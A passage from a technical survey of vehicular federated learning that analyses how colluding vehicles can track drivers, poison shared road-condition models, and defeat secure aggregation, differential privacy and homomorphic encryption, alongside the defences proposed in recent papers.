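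*Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) adapts pairwise masks and secret sharing to this layout, so that each vehicle can learn the combined result of its neighbours without seeing their separate models. This protects the separate models only if the vehicle has enough neighbours. In the earlier example of three vehicles in a line, the vehicle at one end held 2.0 from 100 samples, and its only neighbour, in the middle, held 1.0 from 300. After the exchange, the end vehicle had their weighted average, 1.25. Even with masks, it could recover its neighbour's value as (400 × 1.25 − 100 × 2.0) / 300 = 1.0.

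Overlapping neighbourhoods create another risk. If two colluding cars receive sums from groups that differ only by the target, they can subtract one sum from the other to recover the target's contribution. With a single server, the two groups take part in successive rounds, but here both sums can come from the same round. Requiring a minimum number of neighbours would prevent the simplest subtraction, but neighbouring cars would also have to limit how much their groups overlap.

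### Linking pseudonyms from pooled sightings

Colluding vehicles can also expose a driver's movements without using model updates, by pooling the safety messages they receive and linking the pseudonyms in them. Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues argue in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* that simply changing pseudonyms is not enough when an attacker hears all the traffic in an area. A car at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres a second, so if one pseudonym disappears and a new one appears 14 metres further along the same lane a second later, both probably belong to the same car.

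An attacker can learn something useful without intercepting every message. *Connected Vehicles* found that an attacker with two fixed listening stations could identify a target's zone 78% of the time and its road 40% of the time. Pseudonym changes increased the number of stations the attacker needed. Colluding cars could provide wider coverage, since they already have receivers and travel on the same roads as the target.

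In *BOTVEILLANCE*, Garip, Reiher and Gerla (2018) studied how well hacked vehicles can work together to track another car. They ran 150 two-hour simulations with 3,600 cars each. The target drove about 70 kilometres and changed its pseudonym at the same time as nearby cars, with a few seconds of radio silence afterwards. The hacked vehicles tracked it along up to 85% of its route and identified its destination 90% of the time.

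In the standard setting, a fifth of the cars near the target were colluding. That is a very large share for an attacker to hack, though tracking declined only slowly with fewer colluding cars. Each setting had only ten runs, so 90% means nine correct destinations out of ten. The traffic was simulated, but the results directly concern colluding vehicles, unlike the image and census experiments on model updates.

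Mix-zones are a common proposal for making pseudonyms harder to link. They are small areas, often at junctions, where vehicles encrypt their safety messages and change pseudonyms. A roadside unit gives the encryption key to every legitimate vehicle that enters. An outsider sees vehicles enter with old pseudonyms and leave with new ones, but can't see the changes.

Khodaei and Papadimitratos found that an outside listener could still link about 73% of pseudonyms outside rush hour and 62% during it by comparing the times, speeds and road layout at the zone's entrances and exits. The share was lower during rush hour because more cars in the zone could plausibly match each departing car. When half the vehicles also broadcast messages from cars that did not exist, the share of linked pseudonyms fell from about 68% to about 18%.

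Neither the encryption nor the imaginary cars used as decoys would stop a colluding vehicle inside the zone. It receives the same key as the other vehicles and can read the messages while the pseudonyms change. For safety, legitimate vehicles also receive a filter for ignoring the decoys, which a colluder could use to remove them from its records. Garip and colleagues consider it very likely that an attacker with many hacked cars would have one in the target's zone.

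Khodaei and Papadimitratos treat vehicles that collude inside a zone as equivalent to a colluding roadside unit. They calculate that all the authorities and roadside units would have to cooperate to link every pseudonym to a real identity through their records. This calculation does not cover an insider who follows a car's broadcast positions through the zone. They mention insiders who leak zone keys but leave that case to future work.

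Garip and colleagues suggest that cars broadcast their size less precisely, since exact dimensions help colluding vehicles recognise them. They also suggest that a car could send encrypted messages during radio silence to a roadside unit, which would remove the pseudonym before broadcasting them. Nearby cars would still receive the safety information, but the driver would have to trust the roadside unit. Limiting each car to one active credential would not prevent tracking, because the colluders only need to listen.

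Tracking can also reveal who sent a masked update, because secure aggregation hides only the update's contents. In Liu and Papadimitratos's design, a vehicle connects to the training server under its current pseudonym. If the server's operator combined its connection records with sightings from colluding cars, it could work out where the sender was when it connected. A trail of sightings that ended at the same house every evening would probably identify the driver.

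## How colluding vehicles can corrupt the shared model

Colluding vehicles can also poison the shared model, so that every car in the fleet learns the same mistake. Poisoning takes three main forms:

- Label flipping: a vehicle trains on real data with false labels, such as pictures of a road under water marked "dry".
- Direct manipulation: a vehicle alters the update itself, for example by adding random noise or reversing its direction.
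- Backdoor: a vehicle teaches the model to fail only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular position in a safety message. The model otherwise behaves normally and passes ordinary tests.

Label flipping takes the least skill, because the vehicle's normal training software turns the false labels into a false update. According to *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025), the attacker needs hardly any extra knowledge or computing power.

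Coordination makes each attacker less conspicuous. To raise the average of ten equally weighted values by 1, a lone attacker has to send a value 10 too high, while five attackers each need to send one only 2 too high. Attackers who agree on a false label also push the model in the same direction, whereas unrelated errors partly cancel. They can agree on the label once, before training starts, so *XFED*'s objection that large-scale collusion is hard to sustain applies less here than to attacks that need new instructions every round. However, coordination makes the attackers' updates resemble each other, and several defences check for this resemblance.

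### Flooded roads classified as dry

Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 40 vehicles, 12 of them malicious, that trained on photographs of road surfaces taken by car cameras. The server picked eight vehicles at random for each of 60 rounds. The models learned to judge friction (six labels from dry to ice), surface material or unevenness. The attackers relabelled water as dry, gravel as asphalt, and severely uneven roads as smooth.

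The study measures attack success as the share of images from the attacked class that the model puts in the attackers' chosen class. With plain averaging, attack success rose by 36 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task, while overall accuracy fell by only 4 to 5 points, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. The model's ability to recognise the attacked class fell by about 23 points, but that was only one of several classes. If the six friction classes are equally common, losing 24 points in one of them lowers overall accuracy by just 4.

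The increase in attack success may be overstated. The study reports that one undefended model recognised 54% of gravel images correctly and mistook 50% for asphalt. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both describe the same images. The 23-point fall in recognition is the safer measure, and it is still serious for a car that uses the model to set its speed.

The attack did more damage when more vehicles were malicious. In the friction task, the attack success rate for one model, EfficientNet-B1, was 4% with no attack, 25% when 8 of the 40 vehicles were malicious, 33% with 12, and 49% with 16.

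Ordinary accuracy treats all mistakes alike, although mistaking ice for a dry road is worse than mistaking a wet road for a dry one. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore arrange the labels by danger and give each prediction a weight:

$$d_{i,j} = \left(\frac{e}{2}\right)^{|i-j|}, \qquad \text{Error} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i n_{i,i}}{\sum_{i,j} d_{i,j}\, n_{i,j}}$$

Here $n_{i,j}$ is the number of images with true label $i$ and predicted label $j$, and $e$ is about 2.718. A correct prediction has a weight of 1, a mistake of one step has a weight of 1.36, and a mistake of five steps, such as confusing ice with dry, has a weight of 4.64. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right and the other 20 are each one step off, the error is 1 − 80 / (80 + 27.2), or about 25%. If those 20 are each five steps off, the error is about 54%.

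This measure depends only on the distance between two labels, so calling a dry road icy counts as much as calling an icy road dry. It therefore gives the same weight to a mistake that slows traffic and one that can cause a crash.

### Averages that resist false values

Robust aggregation combines updates while limiting the influence of abnormal ones. Suppose five vehicles send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 5 and 5 for one parameter, and the two fives come from colluding attackers. The average of the three honest values is 1.0.

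- The mean of all five values is 2.6, so the attackers have moved the result a long way.
- The median, or middle value, is 1.1.
- A trimmed mean drops the same number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 5, with a mean of about 2.37. Dropping two leaves only the median.

The trimmed mean helps only if it drops at least as many values at each end as there are attackers. The median fails once attackers are in the majority. For example, if three of five vehicles collude and send 5, the median is 5 whatever the other two send.

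These rules can also discard what honest cars have learned. If the two fives came from the only cars that had driven on ice, the median would ignore them. In the 2025 road-condition tests, the median lowered attack success from 49% to 35% for the DeiT-Tiny model in the friction task. For ResNet-18 in the unevenness task, it raised attack success from 50% to 63% and lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 56%.

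Another rule, Krum, keeps only the update closest to all the others, which is 1.1 in the example. In most of the tests, Krum did worse than plain averaging. Liu and Papadimitratos suggest this is because using one vehicle's model gives up the benefit of training together and does great harm if that vehicle is malicious.

### Dishonest majorities in small rounds

Robust rules usually assume that most participants are honest. In the 2025 simulation, only 12 of the 40 vehicles were attackers, but the server used eight vehicles at a time, so attackers could still outnumber honest vehicles in a round. If the server drew the eight at random and excluded nobody, attackers would form a majority in about 4% of rounds (about two of the 60) and at least half of the group in about 17% (about ten).

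Colluding vehicles can corrupt the median even when they make up only half of the participants. If four honest vehicles send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and four attackers send 5, the median is halfway between 1.2 and 5, or 3.1. All the vehicles, including the honest ones, then start the next round from the corrupted model.

Larger rounds reduce this risk. With the same share of attackers (30 of 100 vehicles), a random draw of 20 vehicles contains a malicious majority about 0.8% of the time and at least ten attackers about 3% of the time.

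A roadside unit often cannot add more vehicles to a training round, and a few colluding cars that gather near it can outnumber the honest ones in range.

### Finding and excluding the attackers

A server can also try to identify poisoned updates and exclude them. FLARE, a defence Liu and Papadimitratos proposed in 2025, uses the model's last layer, where each label has its own output unit. Honest vehicles train the "water" unit to respond to water, while attackers train the "dry" unit to respond to it. The two groups' updates therefore change these two units in opposite directions but change the others in largely similar ways.

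In each round, the server adds up the vehicles' changes to each unit and assumes that the two units with the largest totals are under attack. It then groups the updates by their changes to these two units and discards the outliers. If it discards a vehicle's updates too often, it bars that vehicle from further training.

With EfficientNet-B1, FLARE reduced attack success in the friction task from 33% to 7%, close to the 4% measured without an attack. With DeiT-Tiny, it reduced attack success only from 49% to 40%, which was worse than the median's 35%. Liu and Papadimitratos acknowledge that a large gap remained between their defence and training without an attack.

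FedTrident, Liu and Papadimitratos's 2026 successor, also compares the direction of the vehicles' changes to look for the units under attack. The server then splits the updates into two clusters and discards the denser one, because attackers' updates tend to be more alike than honest ones.

FedTrident also replaces the simple count of discarded updates with a rating. A vehicle starts at 0.80 and gains 0.05 each time its update passes. Each failure subtracts 0.15 times the number of failures in a row. An honest vehicle can therefore recover from one unusual update, but three failures in a row lower the starting rating to 0.65, 0.35 and then 0, when the server bars the vehicle.

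When the server bars a vehicle, it also subtracts that vehicle's past contributions from the shared model. This removes the damage only approximately, because other vehicles have since trained on the corrupted version. The server gives all accepted updates equal weight, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to have more data.

The new tests used 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, and 20 of the 100 were drawn for each round. Attack success averaged 3.4% with FedTrident and 5.2% in training without an attack, across six models and three tasks. In tests with three of the models, detecting poisoned updates left attack success at about 10%. Barring vehicles lowered it to about 6%, and removing their past contributions lowered it further, to about 3%.

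Attackers who changed their target during training did little better. In one test, they relabelled water as wet for ten rounds and then as dry. Attack success was 2.9% with FedTrident and 18.2% with FLARE.

Oddly, the model under attack recognised the targeted class better than a model that was never attacked. One possible reason is an optional check in which the server rejects a new model if it has become much worse at recognising that class. This would favour the targeted class over others, and overall accuracy was slightly lower than without an attack (79.1% against 80.3%). The check also requires the server to have its own labelled test images.

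Dividing the updates into two clusters could harm honest vehicles. Liu and Papadimitratos had avoided fixing the number of clusters in their 2025 paper because some rounds contain no attackers. Once FedTrident has barred all the attackers, later rounds contain none, but the server still looks for a bad cluster. Attack success also stayed low in tests with no malicious vehicles, but this result does not show how many honest vehicles the server barred.

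### Poisoning without a central server

Decentralised training has no server that can bar an attacker from the whole fleet, but the attacker's influence has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Demir and colleagues, for instance, needed dozens of corrupted vehicles to mislead most of the network in their backdoor tests.

Label flipping also required many vehicles. The researchers relabelled malicious safety messages as harmless on the vehicles that were connected to others for most of the time:

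| Vehicles attacked | Malicious messages accepted, half of the labels flipped | Malicious messages accepted, all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46% | 54% |
| 47 | 51% | 70% |
| 70 | 65% | 86% |

Choosing the vehicles that belonged to the largest connected groups gave similar results. Even a vehicle that trained alone on correct labels accepted 23% of malicious messages, so the attack did not cause all of these errors. When all of that vehicle's malicious labels were flipped, it accepted every malicious message.

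These figures are averages over the whole network. A car surrounded by attackers mixes its model mainly with theirs, so its model could be badly corrupted even when the average looks good. Colluders who drive together could do this to the cars around them.

Demir and colleagues tested two defences that clean a vehicle's data before training. Against label flipping, the vehicle sorts its messages into two clusters, one mainly harmless and one mainly malicious, and removes any message labelled harmless that lies closer to the malicious cluster. This caught 78% of the altered messages but also removed 27% of the harmless ones. The version they used to clean the training data used the labels from before the attack, which a real vehicle would not have. Detection of malicious messages improved by 23% on average.

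The vehicle defends against backdoors by removing messages whose reported positions are unusually far from the median. This improved detection by about 38% on average. It would probably work less well against a trigger that resembled a common position.

### Groups led by one vehicle

Some designs let one vehicle lead a group. The leader collects and averages the other members' updates, then sends the result to a central server over the mobile network. It has much the same power as a roadside unit that aggregates updates, but almost any car may become a leader, and the role passes from car to car as traffic moves.

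*Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2025) tests a defence for this layout. Each leader checks whether a member's update is unusually large or points in an unusual direction. It also rates members on their past accuracy, how regularly they contribute and how often their updates have looked suspicious. The central server applies similar checks to the leaders. To detect colluding leaders, it also compares each group's average with the others and temporarily blocks any group whose average deviates from the rest.

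In the main simulation, 25 vehicles drove in an area of one square kilometre and trained a shared model to recognise handwritten digits. The model reached about 95% accuracy without an attack. In the attack, a fifth of the vehicles added strong noise to their updates, reversed the updates' direction, or did both. This reduced accuracy by 5% to 7% without the comparison between groups and by 2% to 3% with it.

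HaghighiFard and Coleri do not say how many of the attackers were leaders. Some of the improvement may have come from detecting groups whose ordinary members had corrupted the average, which is easier than detecting leaders who coordinate. The comparison also depends on most groups being honest. If colluders led most of them, the honest groups would be the outliers.

The check for unusually large updates cannot reject any update, however large, in a group of nine or fewer. It rejects an update whose size is at least three standard deviations from the group's mean, but an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. If five updates have sizes of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100, the mean is 20.8 and the standard deviation is 39.6, so the largest update is only two standard deviations from the mean. With 25 vehicles divided into several groups, many groups probably had nine or fewer, and the other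 checks would have had to catch the attackers in them.

### Manipulated trust scores

Colluding vehicles can also attack ratings like these. If the system gives priority to trusted vehicles, attackers can try to raise their own scores or lower those of honest vehicles before sending any false updates.

*Fed-DTB* (Alruwaili, Islam and Gondal, 2025) combines seven factors in a trust score: intrusion alerts, network connection, the vehicle's condition, energy use, compliance with traffic rules, contribution to training and user feedback. A serious intrusion alert sets the score to zero. The server selects the vehicles with the highest scores and gives their updates more weight.

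Each vehicle computes its own score and sends it to the server, so a hacked car could suppress its intrusion alerts and report perfect health. Alruwaili and colleagues acknowledge that tampering at the source remains a possible weakness. Colluding drivers could also manipulate user feedback by praising each other's cars.

The contribution factor rises with the size of a vehicle's update and the amount of its data. A large poisoned update could therefore improve the vehicle's score, unless an alert cancels it.

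In the experiments, a fifth of the vehicles had noisy data and random labels. In the test with 100 vehicles, the system had excluded 56 by the tenth round, so at least 36 of those had not been given such data. Accuracy still reached about 86%, but the excluded vehicles might be the ones that drive on unusual roads or have poor connections.

When vehicles rate each other's trustworthiness, a colluding minority can get higher average ratings than the honest majority. Suppose three colluding cars rate each other 1 and every honest car 0. Four honest cars rate each other 0.8 and, having noticed some bad data, rate the colluders 0.3. Each colluder then averages 0.53 (two ratings of 1 and four of 0.3), while each honest car averages 0.40 (three ratings of 0.8 and three of 0).

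Xiang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Autonomous Vehicle Group Formation in a Collusive Attack Scenario*, address this problem by analysing which vehicles trust each other. Their method is based on PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which gives a recommendation more weight if its source is also well recommended. A recommendation from a car that few others trust therefore has little effect. They report better security and stability than existing methods provide.

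Colluding vehicles can still make each other appear more trustworthy, much as groups of websites link to each other to rise in search results. The method would work best if some vehicles were known to be honest from the start.

### Inspecting updates or hiding them

FLARE, FedTrident and the median all require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides by revealing only their sum. If five vehicles sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 5 and 5, the server would receive only the total, 13. Five honest vehicles that each sent 2.6 would produce the same total, so the server could not compute the median or detect the two false values of 5.

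An operator that inspects every update can look for poisoning but could also infer drivers' routes and habits. Hiding the updates gives drivers more privacy but also makes poisoning harder to detect. FedTrident's server inspects every update.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this conflict. Vehicles can clean their own data before training, as in the tests by Demir and colleagues, but this depends on the owner's honesty. Alruwaili and colleagues judge the vehicle rather than its update, so their design can include secure aggregation, but the server then relies on scores it cannot verify. Joo and colleagues let each device vote only on whether a parameter should go up or down, which limits the damage a single device can do.

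The server could also inspect only group averages. HaghighiFard and Coleri's comparison between groups needs only one combined update from each group, so members could in principle use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from the leader. The leader could then no longer check members itself, and blocking a group would also exclude its honest vehicles. Larger groups would protect privacy better but make the attacker harder to find.

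Multiparty computation offers a more direct solution. Several servers each receive one part of every update, and no part reveals anything by itself. Together, the servers can inspect the updates and publish only the resulting model. The updates stay private as long as the servers do not pool their parts, so the servers need independent operators rather than a single carmaker running them all.

Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, tested both robust aggregation and multiparty computation. They call both "secure aggregation", though most of their results concern resistance to poisoning rather than secrecy. Twenty simulated cars, five of them malicious, learned to recognise the colour of traffic lights. The study compared 14 ways of combining updates under seven kinds of poisoning.

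With plain averaging, the shared model was 99.7% accurate without an attack and stayed at about 98% or higher under six of the seven attacks. The seventh, a scaling attack in which malicious cars combined a backdoor with enlarged updates, reduced accuracy to 51.3%. Several robust aggregation rules kept accuracy above 99% in every test. Two others, FoolsGold and CONTRA, reached 51.2% even without an attack.

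High overall accuracy is weak evidence of safety here. The scores 51.20%, 45.88% and 2.92% appear repeatedly among the failed models and add up to exactly 100%. They are probably the shares of the three colours in the test images, which would mean that each of those models gave the same answer for every light. If so, a model could get every light of the rarest colour wrong and still be 97% accurate. As with the road images, a targeted attack could do serious harm without changing overall accuracy much.

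Mia and Amini tested multiparty computation with FLTrust, a rule in which the server computes its own update and gives more weight to vehicles whose updates point in a similar direction. With the fastest protocol they tried, 50 rounds of FLTrust took 13.99 hours, or about 17 minutes per round, compared with 4.05 hours for plain averaging. FLTrust also needed about 3 million communications, 14 times as many as plain averaging. Both ran on a single ordinary computer, so dedicated servers should be faster, but FLTrust would still need much more time and communication than plain averaging.

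## What noise and encryption protect, and what they cost

Adding noise to a model update makes it reveal less to anyone who reads it, while encryption limits who can read the update but leaves the underlying values unchanged. Participants who collude can defeat either protection by subtracting noise they know about or sharing keys.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what others see. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition:

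$$P(A(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in E) + \delta$$

Here $A$ is a training method that uses random numbers, $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, and $E$ is any set of possible results. The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. With a budget of 1, adding or removing the record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. With a budget of 8, that limit rises to almost 3,000 times.

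Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain hospital trip is in a car's training data. Leaving $\delta$ aside, after seeing the result, the observer can be at most 73% sure the trip is there if the budget is 1, and at most 98% sure if the budget is 4. These limits hold for any attack, and a real attack may reveal much less.

### Clipping and noise

A vehicle can meet this definition by changing each training step. It first clips the gradient of each training example to a maximum length. If the limit is 1.2, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.72, 0.96). The vehicle then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. Without clipping, one unusual example could produce a gradient so large that the noise would not hide it.

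Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested how adding noise affects accuracy by training classifiers to recognise photographs of hot dogs. ResNet50, an image model already trained on a large photo collection, was right 88.6% of the time without noise and 84.4% with a total budget of 8. The accuracy of DINOv2, a newer model, fell only from 97.2% to 96.4%. The researchers trained only the last layer of each model, so the noise could not damage the layers that were already trained. A carmaker could do the same by training most of a model on its own recordings and only the last layer on customers' data.

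They also tried to reconstruct a handwritten digit from a gradient. The digit was recognisable without noise, but when noise was added at a privacy budget of 8, the attack produced only random dots. The test favoured the attacker, because the image was small and black-and-white and the starting conditions were chosen to make the attack work. A variant that replaces the noise with a penalty during training gave no visible protection, although its inventors had presented it as a form of differential privacy.

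### How the budget grows

Each round reveals a little more, so the budget that describes the whole training run grows. Akarma and colleagues use a standard accounting formula for noise added in every round. Its minimum works out as:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2T \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise relative to the clipping limit. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, the budget is 5.3 after one round, 31 after 20 and 98 after 100. Keeping 100 rounds within a budget of 1 would take noise about 49 times as large.

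Models can rarely tolerate that much noise. In Akarma and colleagues' test with motion-sensor data, a model trained for 20 rounds recognised activities with 94.4% accuracy when participants clipped their updates but added no noise. Accuracy fell to 89.6% with noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ and to 38.2% with $\sigma = 1$. Even at $\sigma = 1$, the formal privacy budget was 31, and this covers only the difference between sending an update and sending nothing. To hide who sent an update, the budget has to cover the difference between any two participants' updates, which can be twice as large, and the same formula then gives about 83.

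### One record or one vehicle

How well a privacy budget protects a driver depends on what the budget covers. If it covers one record, a driver who contributes many records has weaker protection, because the budget is multiplied by the number of records. With a budget of 0.1 per photograph, 50 photographs of the same driver have a combined budget of 5. Together, they can change the probability of a training result by a factor of up to 148, compared with 1.1 for one photograph.

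To protect everything it contributes, a vehicle has to clip its whole update and add enough noise to hide it. Akarma and colleagues do this. In their driver-monitoring system, Gül and colleagues instead clip the gradient of each image, so their guarantee covers a single image rather than a participant's whole dataset, which contains images of three to five drivers.

Salehi and colleagues set a privacy budget for a single parameter in a single round. In their location test, the budget for a whole upload adds up to almost 8,900, because the model has 29,653 parameters with a budget of 0.3 each. The limit is therefore much less strict than 0.3 sounds.

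They also calculated the effect of a privacy budget of 1 for a whole upload. Each parameter would get a budget of about 0.001, and the noise would typically throw off the average of 50 cars' values by about 4.8, even though no car may change a parameter by more than 0.02 per round. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 2.8 million cars. They did not test routing with that much noise.

The noise they used still made their attack on starting points much less accurate. Noise can therefore give useful protection against a known attack even when its formal guarantee is weak. The formal guarantee matters because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but with a budget of 8,900 it rules out practically none of them.

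### Who adds the noise

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of differential privacy by who adds the noise.

With central noise, vehicles send their true updates and the server adds noise to the total. This protects drivers from people who see the finished model, but not from the server. With local noise, each vehicle adds enough noise to protect itself before it sends anything. *Local Differential Privacy based Federated Learning for the Internet of Things* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed local noise for vehicles that report traffic, so that drivers would not have to trust the company collecting the reports.

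Noise added by each vehicle reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server. If 100 vehicles each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 10 rather than 100, because the errors partly cancel. A trusted server could protect the same sum by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.

In Salehi and colleagues' routing simulation, local noise made trips longer. With perfect communication, the average trip took 112 seconds without protection, 188 seconds with independent noise at a privacy budget of 1 per parameter, and 145 seconds with noise coordinated between pairs of cars. The differences are approximate because results varied a lot between runs.

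With distributed noise, each vehicle adds a small share of the noise to its own update, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates so that only their sum needs full protection. This could be nearly as accurate as adding the noise centrally, without requiring a trusted server.

### What colluders can and cannot subtract

Local differential privacy holds no matter what colluding vehicles know about each other's data. Its definition compares two cases that differ only in the protected data, so it already allows for an attacker who knows everything else. Colluders can subtract their own updates from a sum, but the target's noise remains, and no calculation on the noisy result can weaken the guarantee. They may still learn about the target in other ways, such as by driving behind it all day and recording its route.

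The privacy guarantee depends on the noise staying secret. In Salehi and colleagues' paired method, two cars share a random number between 0 and 1. A car sends a 1 if this number is below a threshold set by its parameter, and a 0 otherwise. If the partner reveals the number, anyone who sees the bit can tell whether the threshold is above that number. The team proved that the method then gives no privacy guarantee with a finite budget.

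A proposed compromise is for each car to use the shared number only some of the time and otherwise draw its own in secret. If it uses the shared number 75% of the time, a privacy budget of 1 rises to 2.63, meaning weaker privacy, when the partner reveals everything it knows. With fully independent noise, the budget stays at 1 whatever the partner reveals, but the error in the average was 54% lower with the mixture.

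Colluding vehicles can also weaken distributed noise by subtracting their own shares. Suppose ten vehicles each supply a tenth of the required noise variance (the square of the standard deviation). If four collude, only six tenths of the variance remains, and the standard deviation falls to 77% of the required level. Designers can prevent this shortfall by having each vehicle supply a sixth of the required variance. If all ten are honest, the standard deviation of the total noise is then 29% higher than necessary.

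When vehicles leave early, their shares of the noise are lost too. *SoK* (2026), a review of cryptographic training with differential privacy, notes that the remaining honest vehicles must still supply enough noise for the whole guarantee. If two honest vehicles out of ten might leave and four others might collude, each vehicle must supply a quarter of the required noise so that the remaining four provide enough. To protect against nine colluders, each vehicle would have to add all the required noise itself, as it would with local noise.

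*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) applies the idea to participants who exchange values without a server. Their noise mostly cancels once everyone has finished. The paper proves that privacy holds even if a certain proportion of participants pool what they know, with accuracy comparable to that of noise added centrally. But if a participant drops out early, some noise remains in the result. The method limits this by adding the private values gradually, so the noise can be smaller.

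### Adding encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add updates without decrypting them. One way to do this is to turn addition into multiplication. Suppose vehicles A and B hold the values 2 and 1, and encode a value $x$ as 1 + 101$x$. A's value becomes 203 and B's becomes 102. The server multiplies them and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101², or 10,201:

$$203 \times 102 = 20{,}706, \qquad 20{,}706 - 2 \times 10{,}201 = 304 = 1 + 101 \times 3$$

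The result, 304, is the code for 3, the sum of the two values. The encoding alone hides nothing, so each vehicle also multiplies its code by a random-looking number. The server's product is then the encoded sum multiplied by both of these numbers, which only someone with the decryption key can remove. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The driver-monitoring system and the 2025 study described below use a different scheme, CKKS, which works with decimal numbers and encrypts many of them at once. Its sums match those of unencrypted training except for tiny rounding errors.

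Encryption makes the data larger. In *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (2026), a configuration that used homomorphic encryption sent about 130 megabytes, while another sent about 20. Noise methods can make uploads smaller. Salehi and colleagues' one-bit method reduced a signed upload from 114 to 8.7 kilobytes.

Encryption also leaves the decrypted sum and the finished model exact, so both can still reveal information about a driver. Only noise or a larger group can reduce this leakage.

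### Who holds the decryption key

How well encryption protects drivers depends on who can decrypt their updates. If the server has the key, it can decrypt each update before adding it to the others, so drivers have to rely on its promise not to.

Many encryption designs give the decryption key to the participants and keep it from the server. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, object that all participants usually share one pair of keys. The server has everyone's encrypted updates and any vehicle can decrypt them, so one vehicle colluding with the server is enough to expose the whole fleet's updates. Breaking into one car and copying its key would have the same effect.

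In Yang and colleagues' own scheme, the server and every vehicle each choose a secret key. Each vehicle encrypts its update with a public key that combines the public keys of all the vehicles in the round. To decrypt the sum, the server needs its own secret key and a reply that each vehicle computes with its secret key. Yang and colleagues prove that if the server colludes with all but two of the vehicles, the colluders learn only the sum of the remaining two updates.

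The proof assumes the server follows the protocol. The scheme also needs a reply from every vehicle in the round, so a car that uploads its update and then drives out of range can hold up decryption for the others. Secret sharing avoids this by letting fewer participants complete the decryption, but Yang and colleagues note that tolerating more dropouts this way reduces the number of colluders the scheme can withstand.

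Secure aggregation with masks involves the same choice. It can also work through relays such as roadside units. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2026) proves that, in one such design, a server colluding with up to a set number of participants learns only the sum of the updates from participants that did not drop out.

### Noise and encryption in driver monitoring

Gül and colleagues combined noise with homomorphic encryption in a system that recognises ten kinds of driver behaviour, such as texting or drinking. They simulated six participants on one computer for 120 rounds:

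| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under interception | Accuracy under poisoning | Running time without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 379 s |
| Encryption of all values | 95.8% | 94.8% | 13.8% | 1,238 s |
| Noise | 80.0% | 10.4% | 74.0% | 8,848 s |
| Noise and selective encryption | 82.2% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 9,588 s |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% | 356 s |

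Noise alone took 22 to 23 times as long as plain averaging and lowered accuracy by almost 14 percentage points. Encryption added only 8% to 10% to the running time of noise alone, which is the figure the paper emphasises. Noise and encryption together scored 2.2 points higher than noise alone, but this is probably chance, since encryption does not improve a model and each figure is an average of only three runs.

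The formal guarantee is very weak. The privacy budget is 4 per round, and the team calculates a total of 48.94 for all 120 rounds. That is much better than the 480 from adding up the rounds, but it still allows one photograph to make a result about 2 × 10²¹ times as likely. The noise may hinder particular attacks, but the experiments did not measure what anyone could learn from the updates.

The interception test measures tampering, since eavesdropping alone would not change the model's accuracy. The fall to 10.4%, about the level of guessing, must therefore come from replaced updates. Homomorphic encryption does not prevent replacement, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a false update. The combined system also discards a round if the model suddenly gets worse on a set of clean test images, and this check may explain much of its resistance. The trimmed mean did even better without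 encryption.

Authenticated link encryption such as TLS would also protect the whole update from an outside interceptor. In Salehi and colleagues' simulation, signatures let the roadside unit reject altered updates, and each signature adds 2,420 bytes. Homomorphic encryption is useful mainly against the server, which can still read updates sent over an encrypted link.

It is unclear how well Gül and colleagues' system hides each vehicle's updates from the server. Vehicles encrypt with "the server's public key", yet every vehicle can decrypt the same sum. With ordinary CKKS, the vehicles would need to share a secret key, and any one of them could then help the server read the others' updates.

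The system also encrypts only values above a threshold, which works out to about 1.45. The paper does not state the learning rate or how many values passed the threshold. At a common learning rate of 0.01, the noise from one training step changes a value by about 0.015, so very few values would be encrypted. Selective encryption didn't save time either, taking 1,254 seconds without noise compared with 1,238 for encrypting everything.

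The noise method helped a great deal against poisoning, even though two of the six participants were malicious. Clipping probably explains part of this, because it limits how far one participant can move the model. But a malicious vehicle could skip the clipping, and the server cannot directly measure the length of an encrypted update. The trimmed mean was again more accurate, but it requires access to the individual updates.

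### Encryption without noise

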